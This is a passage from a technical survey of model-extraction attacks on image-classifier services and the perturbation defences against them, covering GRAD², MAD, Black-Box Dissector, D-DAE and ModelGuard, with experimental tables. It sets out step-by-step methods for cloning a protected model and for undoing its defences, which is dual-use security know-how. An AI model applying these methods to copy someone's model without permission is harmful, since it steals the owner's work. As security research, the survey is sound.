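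The all-ones direction is not especially harmful. The paper calls it simply unhelpful, and another fixed direction unrelated to the task might work as well. The all-ones direction has no effect in the last layer, because raising every weight there by the same amount raises all the logits equally, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The steering scores therefore come entirely from the earlier layers.

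### A proxy trained on the attacker's queries

Orekondy and colleagues found that MAD worked best with an untrained proxy. Mazeika and colleagues found that gradient redirection works best with a trained one, provided that it trains on the right images. GRAD² trains the proxy on the attacker's own queries, paired with the protected model's clean answers, for 10 passes through the data, compared with 50 for the clone.

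To test whether a perturbation designed on the proxy also works on the clone, they computed the clone's training step with and without the perturbation and measured how much closer to v the perturbation turned it. Perturbations transferred better from proxies trained on the queries than from proxies trained on the protected model's training data, and very poorly from random proxies. Proxies trained for longer influenced the clone more in the later stages of its training, while briefly trained ones influenced it more at the start. Stopping the proxy's training after 10 passes gave the strongest defence in most cases, so early influence on the clone seems to matter more.

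They suggest that the earlier result favoured random weights because Orekondy and colleagues trained their proxies on the protected model's training data. The objective may also have contributed, because the clean step that MAD works against shrinks as the proxy learns, while v is fixed.

The training procedure assumes that the defender knows which queries belong to the attacker, which a real service rarely does. In the experiments, the defender has all of these queries before the service returns any perturbed answers. In practice, the provider would have to keep retraining the proxy on past traffic, which mixes the attacker's queries with everyone else's. MAD used its usual random proxy, so part of GRAD²'s lead may come from knowing the attacker's queries in advance.

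The proxy also had the same architecture as the clone, a 40-layer Wide ResNet on the two CIFAR tasks. When the attacker switched to VGG-16, the clone's error still rose almost as steeply with the budget.

### Clone errors under four defences

The experiments covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the 200 bird species, each with two Knockoff Nets attackers. One attacker had images from ImageNet categories that overlap with the protected model's classes (183,763 images for CIFAR-10, 161,653 for CIFAR-100 and 30,000 for the birds). The other had unrelated images. All models trained for 50 epochs, and the bird models started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

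Mazeika and colleagues compare the defences both at a fixed average distortion over the attacker's queries and at a fixed rise in the service's own test error. The next table shows the clone's error rate, in per cent, at an average distortion of 0.5. The "random class" column gives results for a baseline that moves probability to a randomly chosen class other than the top one.

| Task and attacker's images | No defence | Random class | Reverse sigmoid | Adaptive misinformation | MAD | GRAD² |
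|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, related | 9.0 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 12.1 | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-100, related | 35.5 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Birds, related | 40.3 | 50.7 | 45.9 | 53.8 | 51.7 | 55.6 |
| CIFAR-10, unrelated | 10.2 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 12.9 | 11.5 | 17.0 |
| CIFAR-100, unrelated | 44.5 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 56.8 |
| Birds, unrelated | 41.3 | 57.1 | 49.7 | 53.4 | 57.1 | 58.3 |

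GRAD² harms the clone most in five of the six rows. Its advantage is clearest on CIFAR-10, where MAD and reverse sigmoid hardly affect the clone at this distortion. Even there, the clone is still 84.5% accurate with related images, compared with 94.0% for the protected model.

On the birds, choosing the class carefully adds much less. Moving probability to any wrong class raises the clone's error from 41.3% to 57.1% when the images are unrelated, and GRAD² adds only 1.2 points more. At smaller budgets, the differences nearly disappear. With a distortion of 0.1, GRAD² raises the clone's error by less than 2 points on every task.

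Customers who read only the top label would care more about the second comparison, in which each defence is allowed to raise the service's test error by one percentage point.

| Task and attacker's images | Random class | Adaptive misinformation | MAD | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, related | 9.8 | 10.4 | 12.6 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-100, related | 38.5 | 38.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 |
| Birds, related | 48.5 | 53.8 | 49.6 | 54.1 |
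| CIFAR-10, unrelated | 12.2 | 12.7 | 15.1 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-100, unrelated | 50.9 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 55.2 |
| Birds, unrelated | 53.8 | 64.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 |

Reverse sigmoid is missing because its distortion exceeded 1.0, which Mazeika and colleagues regard as unusable. They point out that a defender could score very well on this measure just by flattening every answer, since that keeps the labels and destroys all other information.

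GRAD² again beats MAD in five rows, by 0.4 to 4.5 points, but it doesn't always stay ahead with a larger budget. When the service may lose five points, MAD harms the CIFAR-10 clone built from unrelated images more than GRAD² does, with a clone error of 25.9% compared with 22.4%.

Adaptive misinformation does best in one row of each table, both times against an attacker with unrelated images, which is the situation it was designed for. Its detector was good, at least on the CIFAR tasks, and the code repository, *model stealing defenses* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022), uses outlier exposure to strengthen it. Against related images, the defence drops from 61.2% to 41.8% on CIFAR-100. GRAD² does not try to separate attackers from customers, so it has no detector to fool, although access to the attacker's images helps its proxy.

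### Training on the returned labels

Mazeika and colleagues tested a countermeasure in which the attacker with unrelated images trains a clone of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 services using only the returned labels. When the defence is weak, this clone makes more errors than one trained on the full probability vectors, because it has less information. Its accuracy falls less as the perturbation budget grows. They conclude that GRAD² is robust, since the clone's error was higher with labels than with probabilities in most of the settings they tried.

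That description is fair for the weaker settings, where the attacker gains nothing by switching, but it is less reassuring for the strong ones. An attacker who knows the defence can train both clones and keep the better one. Beyond the budget at which the two error curves cross, a larger budget mainly harms the clone trained on probabilities, which the attacker would discard. Any figure for that clone therefore overstates the protection at those budgets.

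The worked example shows why an attacker can still do well using only labels. At a budget of 0.4, the service returns (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the label is still class 1, so an attacker who reads only the label removes the whole perturbation. At 0.8, the label changes to class 3, and the same attacker gets a wrong label. The label-only bound therefore doesn't apply to GRAD², but the defence exceeds it only to the extent that it returns wrong labels. As with MAD, the wrong labels occur where the classifier is uncertain. Related photographs probably produce fewer uncertain answers, so an attacker who has them would probably do better with labels than the attacker in the test.

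A defender could require the top label to stay the same, but would then have less power to steer the gradient. In the example, keeping class 1 on top limits the objective to 1.33 at any budget, compared with 2.8 for the unrestricted answer at a budget of 1.4. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) imposes this rule in a similar linear problem, where the score of class k is −log yₖ and the defender needs no proxy. The 2026 defence of Ullah and Khojasteh uses a hidden proxy and scores each class by an inner product with a chosen direction. It also never changes the top label, so the label-only bound applies to both defences.

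Mazeika and colleagues did not test a recovery attack. In the example, an attacker who knew the budget and the two classes involved could restore the clean vector exactly by moving 0.2 back. How well an attacker could guess those classes is an open question. Tang and colleagues' recovery experiments include MAD but not gradient redirection.

### Steering the clone toward a planted answer

The defender can choose any direction for v, so v can do more than hinder the clone's training. Mazeika and colleagues used it to plant a watermark, an unusual response that the owner could later look for in a suspected copy. They picked an image x* and a label y* at random and set v to the training step the clone would take if trained on x* with the label y*.

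The steering score of class k then estimates how much the clone's probability of y* on x* would rise if the clone were trained to label the attacker's current query as class k. The defender shifts probability towards the class with the highest score. Training on each answer moves the clone slightly towards the planted response, even though the attacker never sees x*.

An earlier watermarking method, by Szyller and colleagues, returns wrong labels for a small share of queries, and the owner later tests a suspected copy on those images. The attacker has the images in the copy's training set and could try to find and remove them. With gradient redirection, the owner can choose a test image that nobody has ever sent to the service.

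In the experiment, an attacker trained a clone by querying the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 services with unrelated images. Each run planted one image-label pair (x*, y*), and results were averaged over three pairs. The trained clone gave y* an abnormally high probability on x*, compared with the probabilities it gave y* on other test images and random labels on random images.

The defender in this experiment could read the clone's weights and recomputed v after every training step, neither of which a real provider can do. A real provider has usually answered all the queries before the attacker starts training, so it would have to plan for the whole training run using a proxy. The paper's discussion of related work says that strong proxies make such reprogramming possible without access to the clone, but the reported experiment doesn't test that. The all-ones results show that a proxy can push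 an unseen clone in one crude, fixed direction. The watermark needs a direction that depends on the clone's current weights, which is much harder to get right without seeing them. Even a reliable watermark would only help the owner prove a theft afterwards, and only if the owner can query the suspected copy.

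## Attacks that discard or recover the probabilities

In most tests of reverse sigmoid, MAD and GRAD², the clone trains on the probabilities as returned. An attacker who suspects a defence can do better by keeping only the top labels and finding a way to learn more from each, or by estimating the clean probabilities and training the clone on the estimates.

### Learning more from each label

Because of the label-only bound, any improvement in label-only training weakens every label-preserving defence. Wang and colleagues (2021) proposed one such improvement in *Black-Box Dissector*. In their example, a bird classifier receives an ImageNet photograph and gives "Anna hummingbird" a probability of 0.136 and "common yellowthroat" 0.117, based on different parts of the picture. A label-only attacker sees only "Anna hummingbird", but covering the part that looks like a hummingbird may make the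 classifier return "common yellowthroat" instead.

The attacker can't see which part matters to the protected model, so the attack uses the clone as a guide:

1. Collect labels for a batch of photographs and train the clone on them.
2. For each photograph, compute a map of the areas that raise the clone's score for its top class. The method, Grad-CAM, weights the network's internal feature maps by the gradient of that score and adds them up.
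3. Cover a rectangle with random pixels, choosing its centre at random but favouring the areas that score highly on the map. Do this several times, and keep the version on which the clone gives the original label the lowest probability.
4. From these altered photographs, send the protected model those on which the clone is most confident.
5. Retrain the clone on the original and altered photographs with their labels.

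If the label changes, the attacker has learned a second class for the photograph. If it stays the same, the clone was relying on the wrong area, and training on both versions helps correct that.

The second part of the attack, self-distillation, needs no queries. The attacker takes unlabelled photographs, makes several versions of each with random rectangles covered, and averages the clone's own outputs over those versions. The averages serve as extra training targets that make the clone less likely to memorize individual labels. Memorization is a particular danger when the labels are few or wrong.

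With 30,000 queries and no defence, the attack produced label-only clones with 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 36.3% on the bird species, compared with 74.4% and 28.0% for Knockoff Nets. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from the guided erasing, without which the clone reached 76.1%. Wang and colleagues also tested the attack on a waste classifier sold through Amazon's cloud marketplace, and their clone was 12.6 and 7.3 percentage points more accurate than the clones from two earlier attacks.

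The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results against the two defences that can return wrong labels. Every clone in it trains on labels alone, and all figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Defence and setting | Protected model | Clone, Knockoff Nets | Clone, Dissector without self-distillation | Clone, full Dissector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.56 | 74.44 | 79.02 | 80.47 |
| Adaptive misinformation, τ = 0.5 | 91.23 | 74.13 | 78.66 | 79.95 |
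| Adaptive misinformation, τ = 0.7 | 89.10 | 73.61 | 73.61 | 78.25 |
| Adaptive misinformation, τ = 0.9 | 85.14 | 54.98 | 61.81 | 74.40 |
| MAD, ε = 0.5 | 91.56 | 71.83 | 78.87 | 80.01 |
| MAD, ε = 0.8 | 89.45 | 58.01 | 76.49 | 79.23 |

At adaptive misinformation's strictest threshold, 0.9, the Knockoff Nets clone loses 19.5 points, while the full Dissector clone loses 6.1, slightly less than the 6.4 points the service loses. MAD at ε = 0.8 takes 16.4 points from the Knockoff Nets clone but only 1.2 from the Dissector clone, and customers lose 2.1. On this task, Dissector defeats MAD at both budgets and adaptive misinformation at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. Adaptive misinformation still does some harm to the Dissector clone at 0.9, but few services would accept a 6.4-point loss of their own.

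Self-distillation accounts for much of this. Without it, the clone scores 1.5 points lower when there is no defence, but 12.6 points lower against adaptive misinformation at 0.9. Wang and colleagues explain that both defences in effect add wrong labels to the training set, and that self-distillation keeps the clone from fitting them too closely. The choice of queries may also help against adaptive misinformation, because altered photographs on which the clone is confident are more likely to pass a detector that relies on the protected model's confidence.

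These results weaken the main argument for returning wrong labels, that an attacker can't remove the errors by discarding the probabilities. That is still true of any single answer, but the clone can avoid learning many of the errors if most of the other labels are right.

### Averaging repeated answers

Some defences add new random noise to each answer, which an attacker can reduce by repeating a query and averaging the answers. Suppose the noise added to the probability of "dog" has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. A single answer is typically off by about 0.2. Averaging the answers to 25 queries with the same photograph reduces the typical error to 0.04, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.02. Because independent errors partly cancel, the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries.

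In practice, the noise usually has some bias, because the service must remove negative values and rescale the rest. The average then converges to a slightly wrong vector, which is always the same for a given clean answer. Tang and colleagues make the general point that, for an attacker with unlimited queries, a randomized defence is equivalent to the fixed defence that returns its average.

Even slight inconsistency between answers to the same query leaks information. Tang and colleagues tested a service that replaces each clean vector with the nearest one on a stored list and adds to the list as queries arrive. When they sent the same 50,000 images a second time, fewer than 5% of the answers changed. For the images whose answers changed, averaging the two answers brought the estimate 31 to 46% closer to the clean vector.

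Reverse sigmoid, MAD with its fixed proxy, and adaptive misinformation always return the same answer for the same image, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query. In the smoothing attack, which *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) credits to Lukas and colleagues, the attacker instead shifts, rotates or stretches the image slightly between queries and averages the answers. This helps if the perturbation varies between versions of the image while the clean answer barely changes.

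In Tang and colleagues' tests, smoothing worked poorly against MAD at a distortion budget of 1.0. Compared with training directly on the returned probabilities, it raised the clone's accuracy from 66.2% to 68.4% on Caltech256 and lowered it from 49.9% to 48.8% on the bird dataset. MAD probably pushes the probabilities for nearly identical images towards the same class, so averaging them removes little of the perturbation. Altering the images also makes the unperturbed probabilities less useful for training, since smoothing lowered the bird clone's accuracy by 5 points even without a defence.

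Smoothing is much more useful when the service returns only labels. If the service labels seven of ten slightly altered versions of the husky "dog" and three "wolf", the average is (0.7, 0.3, 0), and the attacker can again tell that the photograph resembles a wolf. Smoothing raised the accuracy of label-only clones in all four of Tang and colleagues' tasks, from 72.5% to 75.8% on Caltech256, from 49.1% to 53.3% on the birds, from 55.5% to 61.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 83.5% to 86.2% on CIFAR-10. Each altered image requires another query, but the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the defence.

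### Learning to undo a fixed perturbation

An attacker can't average away a fixed perturbation but can reproduce it. The reverse-sigmoid formula takes only the clean vector as input, so it works the same way on vectors from the attacker's own classifier. An attacker who knows the formula can train a dog, wolf and truck classifier, take its output (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) for some photograph, and apply the formula with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 to get (0.47, 0.28, 0.24). The perturbed vector and its clean original form one training example. With many thousands of these examples, a small network can learn to approximately recover the clean probabilities from the service's answers.

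Lee and colleagues had already trained such a network in 2018, but they gave the attacker real clean and perturbed pairs for a known defence. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *D-DAE*, turned the idea into a more general attack. It has two stages:

1. **Detection.** The attacker trains classifiers of their own, called shadow models, and uses them to produce clean answers. A further classifier, the meta-classifier, learns to identify the defence from differences between the distributions of clean and perturbed answers.
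2. **Recovery.** The attacker applies the identified defence to the shadow models' outputs and trains a generative network to map the perturbed vectors back to the clean ones. The network then processes the service's answers before the clone trains on them.

An attacker can seldom identify the defence from a single answer, but can do so from a large collection of answers. For two classes, reverse sigmoid at the settings above never returns a confidence above about 0.70. MAD leaves an unusual number of entries close to half its budget, and rounding leaves only a few possible values.

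For the recovery stage, the attacker needs a working copy of the defence and shadow models whose outputs resemble the protected model's. If the shadow models are much less confident, for instance, the recovery network will train on few examples of the near-certain answers that a good classifier gives most often. The attacker doesn't need the protected model's weights, training data or clean answers, but Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows its architecture, which favours the attacker.

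MAD is harder to simulate than reverse sigmoid because the class it favours depends on the image and on a secret proxy. The attacker can't predict that class without the proxy but can often recognize it in the returned vector, and a recovery network can learn to do the same. By contrast, adaptive misinformation's answers to rejected images may contain almost no trace of the clean answers.

### When two clean answers look the same

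Recovery also has a limit that more training examples can't remove. In the two-class case, reverse sigmoid returns 0.68 whether the clean probability is 0.832 or 0.98. Suppose four-fifths of the simulated answers returned as 0.68 came from 0.98 and the rest from 0.832. A network trained to minimize squared error will output their average, about 0.95, for an input of 0.68. That is 0.03 too low for most of the images and 0.12 too high for the others.

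An error of this size hardly affects the clone. The recovered vector has the right top label and a reasonable confidence, whereas the returned 0.68 was 0.30 too low for most of the images. A perturbation that maps two clean vectors to the same returned vector therefore protects the model only if training on one instead of the other would substantially change the clone.

Returning only the label is the extreme case, because every photograph the protected model classifies as a dog gets the same answer. Recovery can replace that answer with the average clean vector for dogs, which gives "wolf" more probability than "truck" but can't show which dogs look most like wolves. When Tang and colleagues ran D-DAE against a service that returned only labels, the clone's accuracy changed by −0.2 to +1.6 points across four tasks. Smoothing gained 2.7 to 5.7 points on the same tasks because its additional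 queries provide new information about each image.

### The earlier defences under recovery

Tang and colleagues tested D-DAE against three of the earlier defences, using Knockoff Nets with 50,000 images. They set MAD's budget to 1.0 and tuned reverse sigmoid to a maximum distortion of about 1.0. For adaptive misinformation, they chose thresholds between 0.25 and 0.7, which lowered the service's accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Each cell under a defence shows the clone's percentage accuracy without recovery, then with it.

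| Task | No defence | Reverse sigmoid | MAD | Adaptive misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.0 | 76.9 → 80.8 | 66.2 → 80.2 | 76.2 → 77.4 |
| Birds | 71.3 | 57.7 → 61.4 | 49.9 → 60.9 | 52.1 → 39.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0 | 62.8 → 63.6 | 59.4 → 63.1 | 63.5 → 61.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3 | 84.9 → 85.6 | 83.6 → 84.8 | 82.8 → 77.3 |

On Caltech256, D-DAE undoes more than four-fifths of the harm that MAD does to the clone, leaving a loss of less than 3 points. On the bird dataset, it undoes only about half. D-DAE shows the same pattern against reverse sigmoid, with smaller effects.

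The version of MAD in these tests must have kept the labels, because the label-only clone reached exactly the same accuracy against it as with no defence on every task. Its accuracy was also unchanged against reverse sigmoid, so an attacker could have used smoothed labels against both defences. On CIFAR-10 that would have given 86.2%, more than D-DAE achieved against either defence. On the other three tasks D-DAE did better than smoothed labels, by 8 points on the birds, so the recovered probabilities contain information that the labels lack.

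The remaining loss on the birds seems to come more from poor simulation than from information the defences destroyed. An amended attack, D-DAE+, trains the same kind of recovery network on better examples and reaches 68.9% against reverse sigmoid and 69.2% against MAD. However, Tang and colleagues say those examples were sampled from around each true clean answer, which a real attacker doesn't have, so the figures are better read as an estimate of what recovery could achieve than as the result of a practical attack.

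Adaptive misinformation resists these attacks much better. D-DAE improves the clone only on Caltech256, by 1.2 points, and on the birds it makes the clone 13 points worse than training directly on the returned answers. The recovery network probably alters some answers that were already clean and can do little to repair those from the misinformation model. Training on labels alone also does poorly on the birds, at 27.3%. Direct training is still the best ordinary attack, at 52.1% compared with 71.3% without a defence, and the service loses only 1 point of its own accuracy. Tang and colleagues' Bayes attack removes this protection, but it relies on the same samples from around the true answers.

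MAD is more effective against Jacobian-based queries. On Caltech256, D-DAE raised the clone's accuracy from 8.5% to 17.9%, while training on labels alone gave 29.9% and training on an undefended service's answers gave 63.2%. Errors in early answers probably also make later queries less useful. An attacker can avoid this problem by using photographs as queries instead.

*QUEEN* reports a second set of tests on CIFAR-10, with similar results for D-DAE. The clone reached 85.3% against reverse sigmoid, 84.4% against MAD and 78.4% against adaptive misinformation. The first two figures are almost the same as without recovery, and the third is nearly 5 points lower than without it. With no defence, smoothing gave a clone accuracy of 65.4% in *QUEEN* but 87.9% in Tang and colleagues' paper, a difference that must lie in how the researchers ran the attack. Neither evaluation is fully independent,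 because each comes from a team proposing a rival defence, and *QUEEN* takes several of its attacks from the other paper.

A large gain from recovery can be misleading, as results for the defence proposed in *QUEEN* show. The defence tracks how much of each class's typical feature region the queries have covered. Once coverage passes a limit, it tries to reverse the clone's gradient by returning a vector close to 2s − y, where y is the clean vector and s is the average output of several shadow models that stand in for the clone. For images outside the typical region, it shifts the features towards the most distant class but stops before the label changes. A clone trained directly on the answers reached 10.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance level. Recovering the probabilities with D-DAE raised that by 68 points to 78.2%, but an attacker who discarded the probabilities reached 81.2%.

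The same caution applies to a journal article that shares two authors with D-DAE. In *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the same two stages and report improving clones by up to 82.42% across five datasets and four defences. If that means percentage points, the clone with the largest gain was below 18% accuracy before recovery, and labels alone might have provided much of the gain. They also report promising results on commercial services hosted by Microsoft Azure and Face++, which is more worrying for a provider because the attacker had no description of the defences. *DiMEx* (2026) cites a newer attack, BESA, that gets past active defences by recovering clean features.

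According to *QUEEN*, recovering the probabilities takes a lot of computation because it requires many shadow models and meta-classifiers. But *QUEEN*'s own defence also needs shadow models, and training ten of them for CIFAR-10 took 94 seconds.

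## ModelGuard and the limit on recovering probabilities

The defences described so far choose their perturbation without considering how an attacker might undo it. Tang and colleagues, who presented ModelGuard at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, assume that the attacker will try to recover the original probabilities. They also assume that the attacker can apply the defence to any probability vector, knows the protected model's architecture and can send unlimited queries. They work out how much error must remain after the best possible recovery, and design one version of ModelGuard to keep that error large.

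### The objective and its constraints

Let y be the clean vector, ŷ the returned vector and r the attacker's recovery method, so that the clone trains on r(ŷ). The defender chooses ŷ to maximize L(r(ŷ), y), the loss between the recovered and clean vectors, under three constraints:

- The distortion ‖ŷ − y‖₁ is at most ε.
- The top label of ŷ is the top label of y.
- The entries of ŷ are non-negative and sum to one.

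An attacker who trains directly on the returned vectors also fits this description, with r(ŷ) = ŷ. For any other training method, Tang and colleagues treat the finished clone's outputs on the queried images as the recovered vectors. They also prove that a larger loss forces the clone's weights further from the protected model's, so the same objective covers attackers who want the exact parameters. The proof assumes that the loss varies smoothly with the weights, which may not hold for neural networks.

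The second constraint guarantees that ModelGuard preserves the top label of each answer, so the label-only bound applies to it. This contradicts Ullah and Khojasteh's claim that no earlier perturbation defence, including ModelGuard, gives this guarantee.

The defender can't solve the problem as it stands, because r is unknown. ModelGuard-W assumes that the attacker recovers nothing, and ModelGuard-S assumes that the attacker recovers as much as possible.

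### The best recovery is an average

Suppose the attacker knows which clean values could have produced a returned value, and how likely each one is. For a guess g at the clean value Y, the expected squared error is

E[(g − Y)²] = (g − E[Y])² + Var(Y)

The attacker controls only the first term, which is zero when g equals the mean. The best recovery under squared error is therefore the average of all clean vectors that could have produced the returned one, weighted by their probabilities:

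r*(ŷ) = E[Y | ŷ]

Statisticians call this the Bayes estimator. In the two-class example of reverse sigmoid, a returned 0.68 could come from a clean 0.832 or 0.98. If the two are equally likely, the best estimate is 0.906, which is wrong by 0.074 either way, a squared error of 0.0055. Using the returned 0.68 instead gives an average squared error of 0.057, so recovery removes about nine-tenths of the squared error even though the attacker can't tell the two cases apart.

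If a defence preserves the top label, this recovery does too, because every vector it averages has its highest probability on that class.

### The Bayes attack and its partial version

The Bayes attack computes this average by brute force. The attacker lists every possible set of clean answers, applies the defence to each, and stores the clean and perturbed answers as pairs in a lookup table. The attacker then finds all pairs whose perturbed answers match those the service returned, within a small tolerance, and averages their clean answers.

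No one can build the full table, since even one answer with 256 classes has far too many possible values. Tang and colleagues therefore use a partial Bayes attack. It treats each answer separately, because most defences perturb answers independently, and it samples only clean vectors close to the true ones. For each of the 50,000 queries, they draw 20 vectors from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over probability vectors) centred on the true clean answer, which gives a table of one million pairs.

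Tang and colleagues defend using the true answers by saying that their attacker doesn't know which samples belong to which image, and that they kept the samples fairly spread out. But the spread they chose shrinks as the number of classes grows. For an entry with a true probability of 0.70, the samples have a standard deviation of about 0.05 with ten classes and only 0.01 with 256. If the returned vector matches mainly samples from the correct image, the average is almost the clean answer.

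This matters most for adaptive misinformation, whose wrong answers are otherwise hard to undo. The table presumably pairs each wrong answer with the samples around the clean answer for the same image, so an attacker can use a returned wrong answer to look up the right samples.

### ModelGuard-W

With r(ŷ) = ŷ and cross-entropy as the loss, the defender would maximize −Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ. This is hard to solve directly, because the function is convex in ŷ and can have many local maxima on the allowed region. Tang and colleagues swap the two vectors and maximize

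−Σₖ ŷₖ log yₖ

Lee and colleagues derived reverse sigmoid from this same quantity. The quantity is linear in the returned probabilities, with a fixed weight of −log yₖ for each class, so a standard linear-programming solver finds its exact maximum under the three constraints.

The husky's clean probabilities are (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) for dog, wolf and truck. Truck has the largest weight and dog the smallest. With a budget of 0.4, the solver moves 0.2 from dog to truck and returns (0.50, 0.28, 0.22). With a budget of 1.0, it returns (0.50, 0, 0.50), a distortion of 0.96. This ties dog and truck, so in practice the service has to leave dog slightly ahead to keep the label.

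The paper's appendix shows that, with an unlimited budget, the solution generally splits the probability equally among the top class and the least likely classes, and gives zero to the classes in between. This removes the alternatives most useful to a customer. For example, the returned vector gives zero to wolf, the only other class to which the protected model gave a substantial probability.

Solving a linear program for every query also takes time. Of the defences Tang and colleagues timed, only MAD and ModelGuard-W added a significant delay.

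### The entropy bound

For ModelGuard-S, they need a measure of how much an attacker can't know about the clean answers after seeing the returned ones. They use the conditional entropy h(Y | Ŷ), where Y and Ŷ now stand for all N clean and returned vectors together. It is high when many widely spread clean answers could explain what the service returned, and low when the returned answers nearly determine the clean ones. For N answers over K classes, any recovery method r satisfies

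E‖r(Ŷ) − Y‖² ≥ (NK / 2πe) · exp(2h(Y | Ŷ) / NK)

In words, the more uncertainty the returned answers leave, the larger the error that every recovery method must make. The proof has three steps:

1. The average is the best recovery, and its expected squared error is the total variance of Y given Ŷ.
2. For a given volume of uncertainty, measured by the determinant of the covariance matrix, the total variance is smallest when the uncertainty is equal in every direction.
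3. Among all distributions with the same covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so a given entropy requires at least a certain determinant.

Suppose the returned answer shows only that one entry lies in an interval of width w, with every value equally likely. The entry's entropy is then log w, so the lower bound on its recovery error is w²/(2πe), or about 0.059w². The best recovery has an error of w²/12, or about 0.083w².

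The Bayes attack attains the smallest possible error, but this equals the bound only when the remaining uncertainty is Gaussian and equally large in every direction. Tang and colleagues state in their conference slides that the attack attains the bound, which is true only in that case. The gap between the smallest error and the bound can be large. If only a few separate clean values are possible, the entropy in the bound is minus infinity, so the bound is zero. With the values 0.832 and 0.98, for example, the real error is 0.0055.

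Taken literally, the bound is also zero for every set of probability vectors. Each vector's entries must sum to one, so the vectors lie on a flat surface within the K-dimensional space, and their entropy is again minus infinity. Leaving out one entry of each vector and replacing K with K − 1 fixes this. The new bound still holds for the full vectors because the error in the remaining entries can't exceed the total error.

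### ModelGuard-S

The conditional entropy equals h(Y) − I(Y; Ŷ), where the mutual information I measures how much the returned answers reveal about the clean ones. The defender can't change h(Y), so ModelGuard-S tries to minimize I within the three constraints. Without the label and validity constraints, this is the rate-distortion problem of information theory, which is to find how far data can be compressed if the result may differ from the original by a limited amount.

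A classical way to compress vectors is quantization, which replaces every vector in a group with one representative. The service can't wait for all the queries before forming its groups, so ModelGuard-S builds them as queries arrive:

1. Start with an empty list of stored vectors for each class.
2. For each new query, compute the clean vector y and its top label t.
3. If no vector on list t is within a distance of ε from y, add y to the end of the list.
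4. Return the first vector on list t that is within ε of y.

Each list contains only vectors with the same top label, so the label never changes. The table shows how the list for "dog" develops when ε is 0.4.

| Query | Clean probabilities | Distance to A | Distance to B | Returned probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) | – | – | (0.70, 0.28, 0.02), stored as A |
| 2 | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.46 | – | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), stored as B |
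| 3 | (0.80, 0.16, 0.04) | 0.24 | 0.22 | (0.70, 0.28, 0.02), which is A |

The third vector is slightly closer to B, but the service returns A because A comes first on the list. With this fixed order, the same image always gets the same answer. If the service always returned the nearest vector instead, this photograph would have received A before the second query and B after it. An attacker who noticed the change would learn that the photograph's clean vector lies near the border between the two groups.

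An attacker who sees only A can't tell which clean vector led to it, so the best estimate is the average of all the clean vectors that lead to A. When Tang and colleagues used more groups, the partial Bayes attack recovered the clean vectors more accurately and the clone improved, which is consistent with the entropy bound. But the algorithm never computes an entropy, and they don't prove that its groups come close to minimizing the mutual information.

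A query that adds a vector to the list receives its exact clean answer, which happens mostly at the beginning. With ε at 1.5, the lists grew slowly after the first 4,000 queries. The defence needs little memory and adds almost no delay.

Customers lose detail but still get some information about the model's confidence. To measure how much, Tang and colleagues used the top returned probability as a score to separate familiar images from unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) ones. The AUROC is the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. It stayed at 0.8 or above for budgets up to 0.75 and, in most cases, above 0.7 for budgets up to 1.5. A service that returns only labels has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, because every answer looks equally certain.

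### Clones with and without recovery

The experiments used ResNet50 classifiers for Caltech256 (85.7% accuracy) and the 200 bird species (82.2%), and VGG16 classifiers for CIFAR-100 (75.1%) and CIFAR-10 (93.7%). All the protected models were trained with outlier exposure, because adaptive misinformation needs it. The attack and the three earlier defences had the same settings as in the D-DAE tests. The Knockoff Nets images came from ImageNet or its smaller version, TinyImageNet, and the clones started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Both versions of ModelGuard had a budget of 1.0, as did MAD.

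Each cell below gives the clone's accuracy in per cent, first when it trains directly on the returned answers and then after the partial Bayes attack.

| Defence | Caltech256 | Birds | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 71.3 | 66.0 | 87.3 |
| Reverse sigmoid | 76.9 → 82.8 | 57.7 → 71.4 | 62.8 → 65.4 | 84.9 → 86.6 |
| MAD | 66.2 → 82.8 | 49.9 → 71.2 | 59.4 → 65.3 | 83.6 → 87.2 |
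| Adaptive misinformation | 76.2 → 82.8 | 52.1 → 71.6 | 63.5 → 65.6 | 82.8 → 87.1 |
| Rounding to one decimal place | 79.5 → 81.8 | 63.3 → 66.3 | 63.6 → 64.8 | 86.9 → 86.7 |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.0 → 80.8 | 32.1 → 67.7 | 53.1 → 62.5 | 75.1 → 85.6 |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.7 → 75.2 | 53.0 → 55.6 | 57.5 → 58.7 | 84.1 → 84.6 |
| Top label only | 72.5 → 68.3 | 49.1 → 33.8 | 55.5 → 57.2 | 83.5 → 84.0 |

ModelGuard-W does the most harm to a clone trained directly on its answers, but the partial Bayes attack undoes most of that harm. The attack also removes nearly all the protection of the three earlier defences, but it gains at most 3.5 points against ModelGuard-S. Rounding also groups clean vectors, but because it rounds each entry separately, it creates too many groups to hide much.

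On the bird dataset, two of the recovered clones are slightly more accurate than the clone of the undefended service, so differences of a few tenths of a point are probably not meaningful. The partial Bayes attack also lowers the label-only clone's accuracy there from 49.1% to 33.8%. Tang and colleagues attribute such cases to gaps in the lookup table.

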